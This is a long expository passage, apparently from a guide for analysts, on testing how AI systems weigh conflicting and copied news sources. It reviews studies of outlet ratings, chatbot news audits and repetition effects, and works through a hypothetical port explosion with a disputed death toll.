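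Yang and Menczer measured political lean by subtracting the experts' rating from each model's rating for 2,683 outlets with a known partisan audience in the US. Seven of the nine models rated left-leaning outlets too high relative to right-leaning ones, while GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant lean. Telling the models to answer as a Republican tilted all of them to the right, and telling them to answer as a Democrat tilted all but o1-mini to the left. Ratings came closest to the experts' when the models answered as an Independent or when the ratings from the three roles were averaged. This method assumes the experts are neutral, though, and Yang and Menczer accept that any bias in the experts' ratings would carry over into their results.

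In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models text from the home pages of 2,302 outlets and compared the models' reliability ratings with NewsGuard's. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the outlets it rated unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also called 33% of the reliable ones unreliable. All three models were more likely to call a reliable outlet unreliable if it leaned right. They did worst on outlets that another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, gave medium credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable, Llama 3.1 called 66% unreliable, and Gemini 1.5 Flash split them about evenly between reliable and unreliable.

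A filter that wrongly rejects reliable sources can do more harm than good. Suppose a collection holds articles from 100 reliable outlets and 20 unreliable ones, and a model rejects 33% of the reliable outlets and 95% of the unreliable ones. It removes 33 reliable outlets and 19 unreliable ones. If the 33 lean to one side politically, removing them shifts the collection toward the other side.

The words that the models gave as reasons are a clue to the cause. "Local news" often accompanied a verdict of reliable, while "Trump", "deep state" and "natural cures" accompanied a verdict of unreliable. Sapienza University of Rome's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* describes later experiments by the same group, in which people relied on rhetoric, style and emotion, while models relied on structural traces and on words associated with reputation or ideology. Neither method includes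 checking whether an outlet's past reports were correct. A home page contains little evidence of past accuracy, so part of the disagreement with NewsGuard may come from missing information.

These models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. But better ratings of outlets wouldn't cover the two best sources in the port file, a hospital registry and a fire-service log, because services that rate news sites don't score either one.

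### The circularity of a trusted list

Developers could instead draw up a list of trusted publishers and check how often a model agrees with them. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues at Google proposed an early form of this test in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They define trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers on controversial or uncertain matters. They distinguish it from truthfulness, which is consistency with reality, and from faithfulness, which is consistency with any given set of documents, even false ones such as a bogus recipe for a cow egg omelette.

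Their trusted publishers are fact-checking organisations that pass a yearly assessment by an international network of fact-checkers. The researchers collected 20,871 claims from these organisations' articles. After setting aside those with mixed verdicts, they had 12,515 false claims and 1,710 true ones. They gave the model the date and the country, then asked, for instance, whether it is true that scribbling on bank notes makes them invalid. Because a model that always answered "no" would be right 88% of the time, they scored balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

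$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{true}) + P(\text{yes not given} \mid \text{false})\big]$$

Always answering "no" scores 50% on this measure. The smallest version of Google's PaLM-2 scored 51% because it answered "no" to nearly everything, and the largest scored 80%.

As with any answer key, the 80% measures agreement with the fact-checkers, including any mistakes they made. The score can't justify the list, because the list determined which answers counted as right. Bashlovkina and colleagues acknowledge that trusted publishers make mistakes. They propose the test for questions where pursuing absolute truth isn't practical, and it is a reasonable stopgap for those questions because the fact-checkers weren't chosen at random.

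Checking a list of trusted sources without circular reasoning requires evidence from outside the list. An analyst who tests the system on accidents that an inquiry has resolved can use the same cases to measure each publisher's accuracy, by comparing its first-week reports with the inquiry's findings. The analyst can also use cases in which trusted publishers were wrong to test whether a model relies on the evidence or on the publisher's name.

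### Three tests of chatbots on the news

Several groups have tested chatbots on questions about current events, letting them search the web and choose their own sources. Their findings range from alarming to surprisingly good.

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study with 22 media organisations. *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, lists providing context, citing sources and separating fact from opinion among the skills the study measured. The article's headline is too strong, because an answer could fail on any of these without containing a false statement. DW, the German broadcaster, took part and found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its own questions but accuracy problems in only 29%, so at least 24% of the answers had a significant issue that wasn't about accuracy.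 Some of the factual errors were basic, such as naming Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him.

In May 2026, Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, published results from putting more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of the election answers failed for other reasons. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* adds that biased answers from Grok mostly leaned right and those from the other three leaned left. In 35% of the answers on foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as RT or the Global Times.

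In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, which reports a test it ran with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary results did, though Google's summaries did much better than Bing's.

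| | EBU and BBC | Forum AI | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | General news | Politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news | 30 questions about 15 known falsehoods |
| **What counts as failure** | A significant issue of any listed kind | An error, bias or a poor choice of sources | Anything short of a clear, correct debunking |
| **Grader** | Journalists at the participating organisations | Forum AI's own AI model, built with experts' input | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact checks |
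| **Comparison** | None | None reported | Four search engines |

NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 narratives, so chatbots could find material that contradicted them. Such material often doesn't exist in the first hours after an explosion. Every narrative was also false, so a chatbot that rejected every claim, including true ones, would have had a perfect score. The test measured only one of the two rates to track, the one for false claims. With only 15 narratives, one more failure lowers a chatbot's score by almost seven percentage points.

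Small changes to a question can also make a chatbot's answers less accurate. In the February 2026 test that Stanford HAI describes, many chatbots correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about the same day's news, but they did worse in Hindi and much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong.

How often chatbots fail an audit depends heavily on how failure is defined, as an earlier NewsGuard audit shows. In 2024 the company tested ten chatbots on 19 Russian falsehoods and obtained 570 responses. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* reports that 152 repeated the falsehood, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 144 declined to answer and 245 debunked it.

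- If only plain repetition counts as failure, the chatbots failed 27% of the time.
- If repetition with a disclaimer counts too, they failed 32% of the time. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* reported this figure as a third.
- If anything other than a debunking counts, they failed 57% of the time.

NPR was similarly strict when it counted debunkings. A response had to open with a correct answer, analyse the premise or the sourcing accurately somewhere, and reach the right conclusion. If it did only some of these, NPR called it "muddled" and counted it as a failure. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Six paragraphs down, it mentioned that it had found no official confirmation. But when NPR compared chatbots with search engines,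 it counted chatbot responses as failures only if they didn't challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, whether or not a user would have clicked on it.

Citing state media is also a doubtful sign that an answer has failed, since a good answer about propaganda may have to cite it. For example, when the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Still, NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, so these citations can be a warning sign.

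Forum AI graded the chatbots with its own model, and the reported results don't include how often that model agrees with human graders. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, who used to run news partnerships at Meta, complains that AI companies are "grading their own homework". But Forum AI also has a stake in the result, since bad scores create demand for outside evaluation, and it launched a tool alongside the study. In *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, Statement asked the four chatbots for comment, and they replied, in essence, that the researchers had presented their own biases as expertise. The chatbots aren't neutral either, but anyone who grades answers for bias does need some view of what a balanced answer looks like.

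NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites and data on false claims, and AI companies are potential buyers, so it gains if people believe that chatbots need such data. In the test with NPR, it chose the narratives and supplied the fact checks, though NPR's staff did the coding and the result was fairly favourable to the chatbots. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the company gives researchers narratives and prompts on request so that they can verify its findings. Broadcasters, which compete with chatbots for audiences, also have interests, as do developers. Google objected to NPR's method, arguing that the questions were rare and that many "failed" responses had given useful context and links.

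A failure rate of about a quarter looks poor next to a perfect reporter but good next to a page of search results. Only NPR's test included a comparison with search results, so only that test can help someone choose between a chatbot and a search engine. The other two help with a different decision, whether to accept an answer without checking it. All three tests give reason to check, since about one answer in four fell short even in the most favourable one.

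### What curated evidence changed

Developers can supply a vetted collection of sources instead of letting the chatbot choose its own. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They asked 15 models to predict the ratings that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to over 6,000 claims, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A model could also answer that it didn't have enough information.

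The score was macro F1. For each of the six labels, precision P is the share of the model's uses of the label that match PolitiFact's. Recall R is the share of PolitiFact's uses of the label that the model reproduces. The two combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the average over the six labels. A model that never answers "Pants on Fire" gets zero for that label, however well it does on the rest.

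In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when answering from memory. Models that reason before answering gained only 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help Google's Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a page. The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the few summaries that best matched each claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and the best result was 0.90, up from 0.27.

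DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by whether they have the right information, not by how they reason over it. Their experiment didn't test reasoning well enough to support the second part. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when a model received six summaries, they included the one about the claim it was judging 98% of the time. The models mostly had to find the answer and copy it. A small Llama model gained only 0.26, so this wasn't trivial, but it is much easier than weighing evidence. Removing the verdicts from the summaries, or removing the matching summary and leaving only related ones, would have tested reasoning better.

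The same applies to the gains from search. GPT-4o's search version linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers without curated summaries, so it, too, often had access to the verdict. The test is also circular, because PolitiFact supplied both the evidence and the answer key.

The study better supports a more modest conclusion, which is that a model does much better with a reliable organisation's findings than from memory when that organisation has already settled the question. In the port case, a collection that includes the final inquiry report would probably lead the system to the right death toll. But no such report exists on the night of the explosion, and DeVerna and colleagues didn't test breaking news.

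Nearly 99% of the sources cited by the GPT models with search were credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but the mix leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded. The lean could reflect a bias in the models or their search tools, or a link between accuracy and political leaning among the available sources. The study's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A closed collection or the open web

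An analyst can restrict the system to a closed collection that someone has vetted or let it search the open web. Each choice has a cost, and a rough calculation shows how they compare. Suppose a closed collection on port accidents contains the answer to 60 of 100 questions, and the system gets 95% of those right. It then gives 57 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and declines 40 times. On the open web the system finds something to say on 90 questions but gets only 80% of them right, for 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. With λ points deducted for each wrong answer, the scores are

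$$\text{closed} = 57 - 3\lambda \qquad \text{open} = 72 - 18\lambda$$

They are equal when λ is 1. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is usual in analysis, the closed collection is better. This assumes that the system declines when the collection has no answer, and the analyst has to test that. If the system guesses on the other 40 questions, the closed collection loses its advantage.

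Somebody has to keep the closed collection up to date, and it lacks any source that whoever chose the documents overlooked or excluded. If the port collection contained only official statements and major newspapers, the system would report 12 deaths and cite excellent sources. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recalls cases in which a chatbot found the only article debunking a conspiracy theory, and the article was in Turkish. A vetted collection of English documents would have missed it.

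Letting a system search the open web is risky because other people decide what it finds. The Russian network in the 2024 audit ran 167 websites with names such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". Lawfare warns that state propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media in this way. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. These conditions are present on the first day after an explosion, when rumours of sabotage outnumber official records.

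Publishing a correction doesn't always stop models from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims circulating online and received misinformation both before and after it published articles on the claims.

Analysts can choose different sources for different questions. For the death toll, they can restrict the system to records made by people in a position to count the deaths, and have it decline to give a number if those records don't settle it. For the cause, a closed collection may hold nothing useful, while the open web may hold the only video of the first seconds. The system can search the web for leads, as long as anything it finds is graded before it enters the summary. Suppose it finds a video from an unknown account that shows a flash near the welding bay, and the fire-service log mentions welding. The analyst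 could grade the video F3, report it with that grade and leave the cause open. The summary should also list which sources the analyst excluded and why, so that a reader who knows the port can object.

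## Testing how the model weighs sources that disagree

A system may report 12 deaths because that figure appears eleven times, even when it has the registry, the log and the ministry's statement. To test for this mistake, an analyst needs to know how much weight each report deserves. They can calculate this if they know how reliable the sources are and which sources copied which.

### What the odds should be

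Suppose the death toll is either 19 or 12, and the analyst considers the two equally likely before reading anything, so the prior odds are 1. The ministry's first counts are right 70% of the time, and the registry and the log are each right 90% of the time. When a source is wrong, it gives the other number.

For two reports, r₁ and r₂, the odds are

$$\frac{P(19 \mid r_1, r_2)}{P(12 \mid r_1, r_2)} = \frac{P(19)}{P(12)} \times \frac{P(r_1 \mid 19)}{P(r_1 \mid 12)} \times \frac{P(r_2 \mid r_1, 19)}{P(r_2 \mid r_1, 12)}$$

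The last factor is what r₂ adds for someone who has already read r₁. If the two sources counted separately, r₁ doesn't help predict r₂ once the true toll is fixed. The last factor is then r₂'s own ratio, so each report multiplies the odds by its own ratio. If r₂ is a reprint of r₁, it gives the same figure whatever happened at the port, so both probabilities in the last factor are 1 and r₂ leaves the odds unchanged.

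The registry's ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and so is the log's. The ministry's is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, because it would give 12 in error 30% of the time if 19 people had died. Counting the ministry once gives

$$9 \times 9 \times \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 35$$

or 35 to 1 in favour of 19 deaths, a probability of about 97%. Someone who treats the ten reprints as ten separate counts gets

$$9 \times 9 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^{10} \approx \tfrac{1}{59}$$

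or 59 to 1 in favour of 12. Including the ministry's own statement as an eleventh count raises this to about 138 to 1. Even six copies, counted separately, would outweigh the two tallies.

Analysts should also check for copying among the sources they trust. If the fire service had taken its list from the hospital, the odds in favour of 19 would be about 4 to 1 instead of 35 to 1. But real counts can go wrong in many ways, so agreement between separate tallies is stronger evidence. If an erroneous count were equally likely to give any of ten wrong numbers, the odds in favour of 19 over 12 would be about 350 to 1, because 19 could be wrong only if the registry and the log had made the same mistake.

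### Reports that are only partly independent

Many reports are only partly independent of one another. For example, a reporter may start from the ministry's statement and then phone a hospital. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) worked out how much weight such reports deserve and tested whether models give them that weight. In the test, two sources each issue three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source, from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (copies).

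| Correlation between one source's reports | What three agreeing reports are worth, in independent reports | Odds in favour of what they report | Weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.4 to 1 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 to 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 to 1 | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right weights. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, overcounted at every level and gave three copies of a report nearly as much weight as three separate reports. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior odds.

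The researchers also tried a common remedy, telling the model to count each source once. When the errors were separate, this made the two strongest models worse. They followed the instruction in all 744 cases and threw away good evidence, which left their probabilities off by about 21 percentage points (root mean square). In the port case, three firefighters who each searched a different part of the quay might all appear under the label "fire service", and counting that label once would discard two of their observations. When the reports were copies, the instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5. A note explaining that copies add nothing, but that separate reports from one source may add something, left the two strongest models' answers almost exactly right.

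The prompts gave the models every number the calculation needs, including the reliability and the correlation, as well as which reports shared a source. The result shows that leading models can do the arithmetic when they have this information. Port files don't include a correlation, and a model that can use one may still fail to detect that ten articles share a source.

### Rank and repetition

Without those numbers, a model has to go by things like the name of the source and how often a claim appears. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured the effect of both on 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional subjects such as people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The sources were also fictional, and included civil registries and newspapers in invented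 places, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. The models therefore had no prior information about which table was right or about the particular source.

The researchers asked about the disputed detail and recorded the probability that the model gave to table A's answer, first without sources and then with them. The preference for A's source is the change:

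$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

If the probability rises from 50% to 70% when a civil registry is named above table A and a social media user above table B, the preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour one position.

Overall, the models ranked government sources first, newspapers second and individuals last, with no clear order between private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. In the port case, this ranking would put the ministry above a newspaper whose reporter had counted bodies at the mortuary.

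Repetition reversed the model's ranking of the sources. The researchers compared a government source with social media users in three ways and measured how far each comparison moved the model's preference from its original level.

| What the model saw, beside one table from a government source | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30 points |
| Two users' tables, identical and shown separately | 34 points |
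| One table with both users' names above it | 6 points |

In the first two settings, all 13 models switched to the users' answer. When two users shared one table, the models kept the government's answer. The switch therefore came mostly from the repeated text, and a second name added little. Under the odds calculation, a second user who had made a separate observation should add some weight, and a repeated table should add none.

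Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of the small model Gemma 3 4B to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model did without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources, this cut the effect by up to 79.2%. The largest cut came when government sources were compared with unattributed tables. There the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

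The training makes a model more consistent but preserves whatever ranking of sources it already had. The training used exact repetitions, so it is unclear whether the model would discount reworded copies. It is also unclear whether the model would still give extra weight to a registry and a log that reached the same figure independently.

### Copies in the news

News collections contain a lot of repeated text. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for *Copies Are Not Confirmations* and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection and so missed many matching articles. Most of the copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner and syndicated columns.

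Four models then received 80 false claims about invented people. The table shows how many claims each model accepted when it had to answer "true" or "false".

| | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are one wire story | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 (3B)** | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| **Phi-4** | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
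| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models knew nothing about these people and accepted true claims at nearly the same rates, so accepting a claim here isn't necessarily gullible. The useful comparison is between columns, since three copies should have the same effect as one report. The copies had a much larger effect on the two small models, and the note didn't significantly change that. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, but the note made it reject every claim, including true ones, even though a copied wire story still counts as one report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. An analyst who labels the port reprints as copies should check that the system doesn't then ignore the ministry altogether.

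Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Different wording is weak evidence of separate reporting, since a journalist can paraphrase the ministry's statement without independently checking the death toll.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by removing copies before the model reads anything. In a simulated news stream, keeping one report from each group of copies lowered the four models' acceptance rate for copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points. Their acceptance rate for true claims fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

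This depends on finding the copies. Software that compares wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues also compared the names, numbers and quotations in two articles, and treated the later one as a copy if it contained few new ones. This method caught 91% of Phi-4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add their own details. Neither method helps against two outlets that agree in advance to publish the same lie.

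### Exchanging two sources' track records

A source's record of being right is better evidence than its rank. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether 13 models use such records, in 500 fictional scenarios. In one, observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Trusted checks have confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports and four of the other's. In separate sessions, the researchers asked each model which observer had the better record and which location the evidence supported. They then exchanged the two records and asked again. The effect of the exchange is

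$$\Delta = P(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{B's source has the better record}) - P(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{A's source has it})$$

The table gives results for the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The numbers are changes in percentage points, except in the first column. The independence column compares reports from separate original records with reports that share one. A negative number in the last column means the model favoured the claim that came later in the text.

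| | Identified the better record | Exchanging the records | Independence | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 100% | 100 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| **Grok 4.3** | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |

All six models could almost always tell which source had the better record, but they differed widely in how much that record affected their choices. Asking a model which source is more reliable therefore doesn't show which one it will follow. Similarly, when Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which source was more credible, the answers contradicted the models' behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

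A small effect isn't always a mistake. If we take the records at face value, a report from a source that is right seven times in eight favours the cabinet it names by 7 to 1, and a report from a source that is right half the time favours neither. Exchanging the records therefore changes the odds from 7 to 1 for one cabinet to 7 to 1 for the other. A careful reader could keep the same answer only if the rest of the evidence favoured one cabinet by more than 7 to 1. Zhang and colleagues didn't define a correct answer because the scenarios contain other evidence, including an earlier trusted record of where the binder was, and because the new reports only partly identify the binder. A model may also have changed its probability without changing its choice, which this test wouldn't detect.

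The results for independence also depend on the design of the scenarios. In those used for the table, GPT-6 Sol's choices followed the track records almost completely, so independence could have little effect and the model seems to ignore it. In another set of scenarios, replacing a shared original record with a separate one moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points, compared with 75.0 for GPT-5.4 and 27.0 for Claude Opus 4.7.

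The order effects are easier to criticise, because the researchers kept the times of the events fixed and changed only the order of the reports. A model with Qwen3.5-27B's tendency might give a different cause for the port explosion if someone sorted the same documents differently. InternVL3.5-14B leaned almost as strongly towards whichever claim came first.

The researchers then tested whether better instructions would help three Qwen models. They restated the facts about each source just before the question, organised the same facts into a list, and finally added a weighting rule. In this rule, they told the model to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence and the time of the events, and warned it against relying on repeated reports or the order of the text.

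| Effect of exchanging the records, all 500 scenarios | Original prompt | Facts restated | Facts in a list | List and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 1.0 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 4.6 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

For the two larger models, the rule mattered far more than the list. Restating the facts also cut their order effects, to 6.6 and 3.3 points. The smallest model still didn't use the track records, though the rule made it respond more to independence. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question, all three models answered correctly every time, with or without the rule, so the rule did no harm in easy cases. The rule hasn't been tested in the same way on the leading models, some of which already use track records without it.

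Models can also give weight to a track record or a source label that is false. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a message's claimed source changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing shows that the message came from that source. Models also adopted wrong answers more often when they already found them plausible. A forged "police report" of sabotage may therefore be especially persuasive to a model that already rates sabotage as likely.

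### Ignoring fiction and unreliable pages

Some pages deserve almost no weight. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, tested whether models leave such pages out when told to. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various websites. In one example, a page in the style of the Encyclopaedia Britannica gives an institute's budget as $11 billion, and a piece of fan fiction has a character recall $9.5 billion. Each document carried a web address, and every prompt warned the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. The test has three tasks:

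- **A single bad source.** Only an unreliable page contains the answer, so the model should say "I don't know".
- **A contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable page give different figures, and the model should give the reliable one.
- **A summary.** The two pages contain different facts, and the model should leave out those from the unreliable page.

The table shows error rates when the unreliable page was fan fiction. For the last two tasks, the range covers three kinds of reliable page.

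| | Single bad source | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 99.8% | 24–28% | 30–46% |
| **o3** | 99.8% | 3–8% | 49–56% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 71% | 7–16% | 7–25% |

In the first two tasks, OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the encyclopaedia or newspaper over the fan fiction, so it could tell them apart. But when fan fiction was the only source with an answer, o3 almost always repeated that answer. In the port case, a system might correctly rely on the fire-service log rather than an anonymous post for the number of deaths, but still take the cause from the post because no other source gives one.

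Writing a summary also led to errors that a direct question might not reveal. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and should be used with caution, but its summary included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that only the fan fiction mentioned. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that a common error was for the model to identify a bad source early on and use it later anyway.

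They also ran the contradiction task on 413 pairs of real articles, one from Reuters and one from a site that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. They inserted a conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Error rates were higher than with the invented documents, probably because both articles read like news. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate rose from 9% to 24%, mostly because it often answered "I don't know" even while stating that Reuters was more trustworthy.

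These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have lower error rates. The scoring is also stricter than an analyst would want, because the contradiction task counted an answer as wrong if it reported both figures.

### What invented sources and forced choices leave untested

Researchers invent sources so that a model's opinion of a real newspaper doesn't affect the result. But reputation matters in practice, and an invented name like "The Melvidra Herald" has none. Metales and colleagues attributed the three copies to Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC, and no model accepted more claims as a result. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer, perhaps because three rivals rarely publish identical text. This one check suggests that results from invented sources won't always apply to real ones.

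The conflicts are artificial too. Schuster and colleagues made both versions of each fact equally plausible, while in a real file one source may describe a likely accident and another an unlikely conspiracy. The tests also tend to specify which sources copied others, or how often each source was right. An analyst with 400 documents has to work these things out, and none of these experiments measured whether a model can do so in a large file.

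Forcing models to choose makes them look more certain than they might otherwise be. When Metales and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro answer "unsure", it accepted only 11% of the claims with one report, compared with 64% when it had to choose. Three copies of the report still raised acceptance from 11% to 59%. Schuster and colleagues added the option "can't be answered", which was the only defensible reply when two equally plausible tables had no source. Several models gave this option a probability below 3%, and the highest average probability was about 59%. Adding the option left the ranking of sources unchanged in 11 of the 13 models.

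Schuster and colleagues also took the probabilities directly, without letting the models reason first. Many current systems reason before they answer, and on the SMeL contradiction task the reasoning models did better. An analyst can therefore use these error rates to decide which mistakes to test for, but can't take any of them as the rate for a particular system.

### A test with swapped labels and no duplicates

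An analyst can run such a test on a copy of the port file, or on files from past accidents whose death tolls investigators have settled. The analyst makes four copies of the file and swaps the source labels in two of them, so that the registry and the log give 12 deaths and the ministry gives 19. The analyst then removes the ten reprints from one swapped copy and one unswapped copy, and asks the system the same question about all four.

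A system that weighs the sources properly should change its answer when the labels change and keep it when the reprints are removed. Other patterns of answers suggest specific faults.

| Version of the file | Weighs the sources | Counts the texts | Follows the ministry | Ignores the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original labels, with reprints** | 19 | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| **Original labels, no reprints** | 19 | 19 | 12 | 19 |
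| **Swapped labels, with reprints** | 12 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| **Swapped labels, no reprints** | 12 | 12 | 19 | 19 |

The first and last patterns both give the right answer on the original file, so that file alone can't distinguish them. A system in the last column may simply favour the larger number, or it may remember the toll of a real accident, which is a reason to use little-known cases.

The swap has to be complete, including labels in headings, web addresses, signatures and phrases such as "a ministry spokesperson". If the fire-service log still has its times and codes under the ministry's name, the system may respond to the mismatch. Exchanging the figures throughout the file and leaving the labels alone has the same effect and is often easier. The registry then needs seven fewer names, because a list of 19 people under a total of 12 would reveal the change. The altered copies contain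 false information, so the analyst should keep them separate from the real file.

Removing duplicates takes judgement as well. Software will find most exact reprints, but someone has to read the reworded articles and check where each got its number. If an outlet reprinted the ministry's statement and also quoted a nurse who counted bodies, the analyst should delete the copied statement and keep the nurse's account.

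Because document order can change the answer, the analyst should test each version in at least two orders and run each order several times, with a new session for each run. A few passes are weak evidence, since a system that passes on 20 different cases could still fail on as many as 14% of similar ones. The question should allow the system to report a disagreement or decline to answer, as it could in real use. A system that gives both figures passes if it states which is better supported and why, and if that judgement changes when the labels do.

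The analyst can also use the pattern of answers to decide what to fix. If the system counts texts, the analyst may only need to remove the reprints before the system reads the file. If it follows the ministry, removing the reprints won't help. The analyst can instead state how often each source has been right, add a weighting rule and run the four versions again.

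## Checking that the cited sources support the claims

Even a system that weighs its sources well can cite the wrong source for a claim. Analysts can catch this mistake by comparing the cited page with the claim. Most evidence on how often it happens is about deep research agents, which search repeatedly on their own and write long reports with citations. A report may contain hundreds of claims, so an analyst has to decide which ones to check and what the results imply about the rest.

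### Four checks on one citation

Suppose a report on the port says "Twelve people died in the explosion" and cites an article in a national newspaper.

| Check | What the analyst finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the page exist?** | The link opens the article. | Pass |
| **Is it on the subject?** | The article is about the explosion. | Pass |
| **Does it support the claim?** | The article says that 12 people died. | Pass |
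| **Is it right?** | The hospital registry and the fire-service log each list 19 deaths. | Fail |

The newspaper had reprinted the ministry's incorrect figure. Even a careful reader could not have found the error from the article alone, because the evidence against the figure was in other documents.

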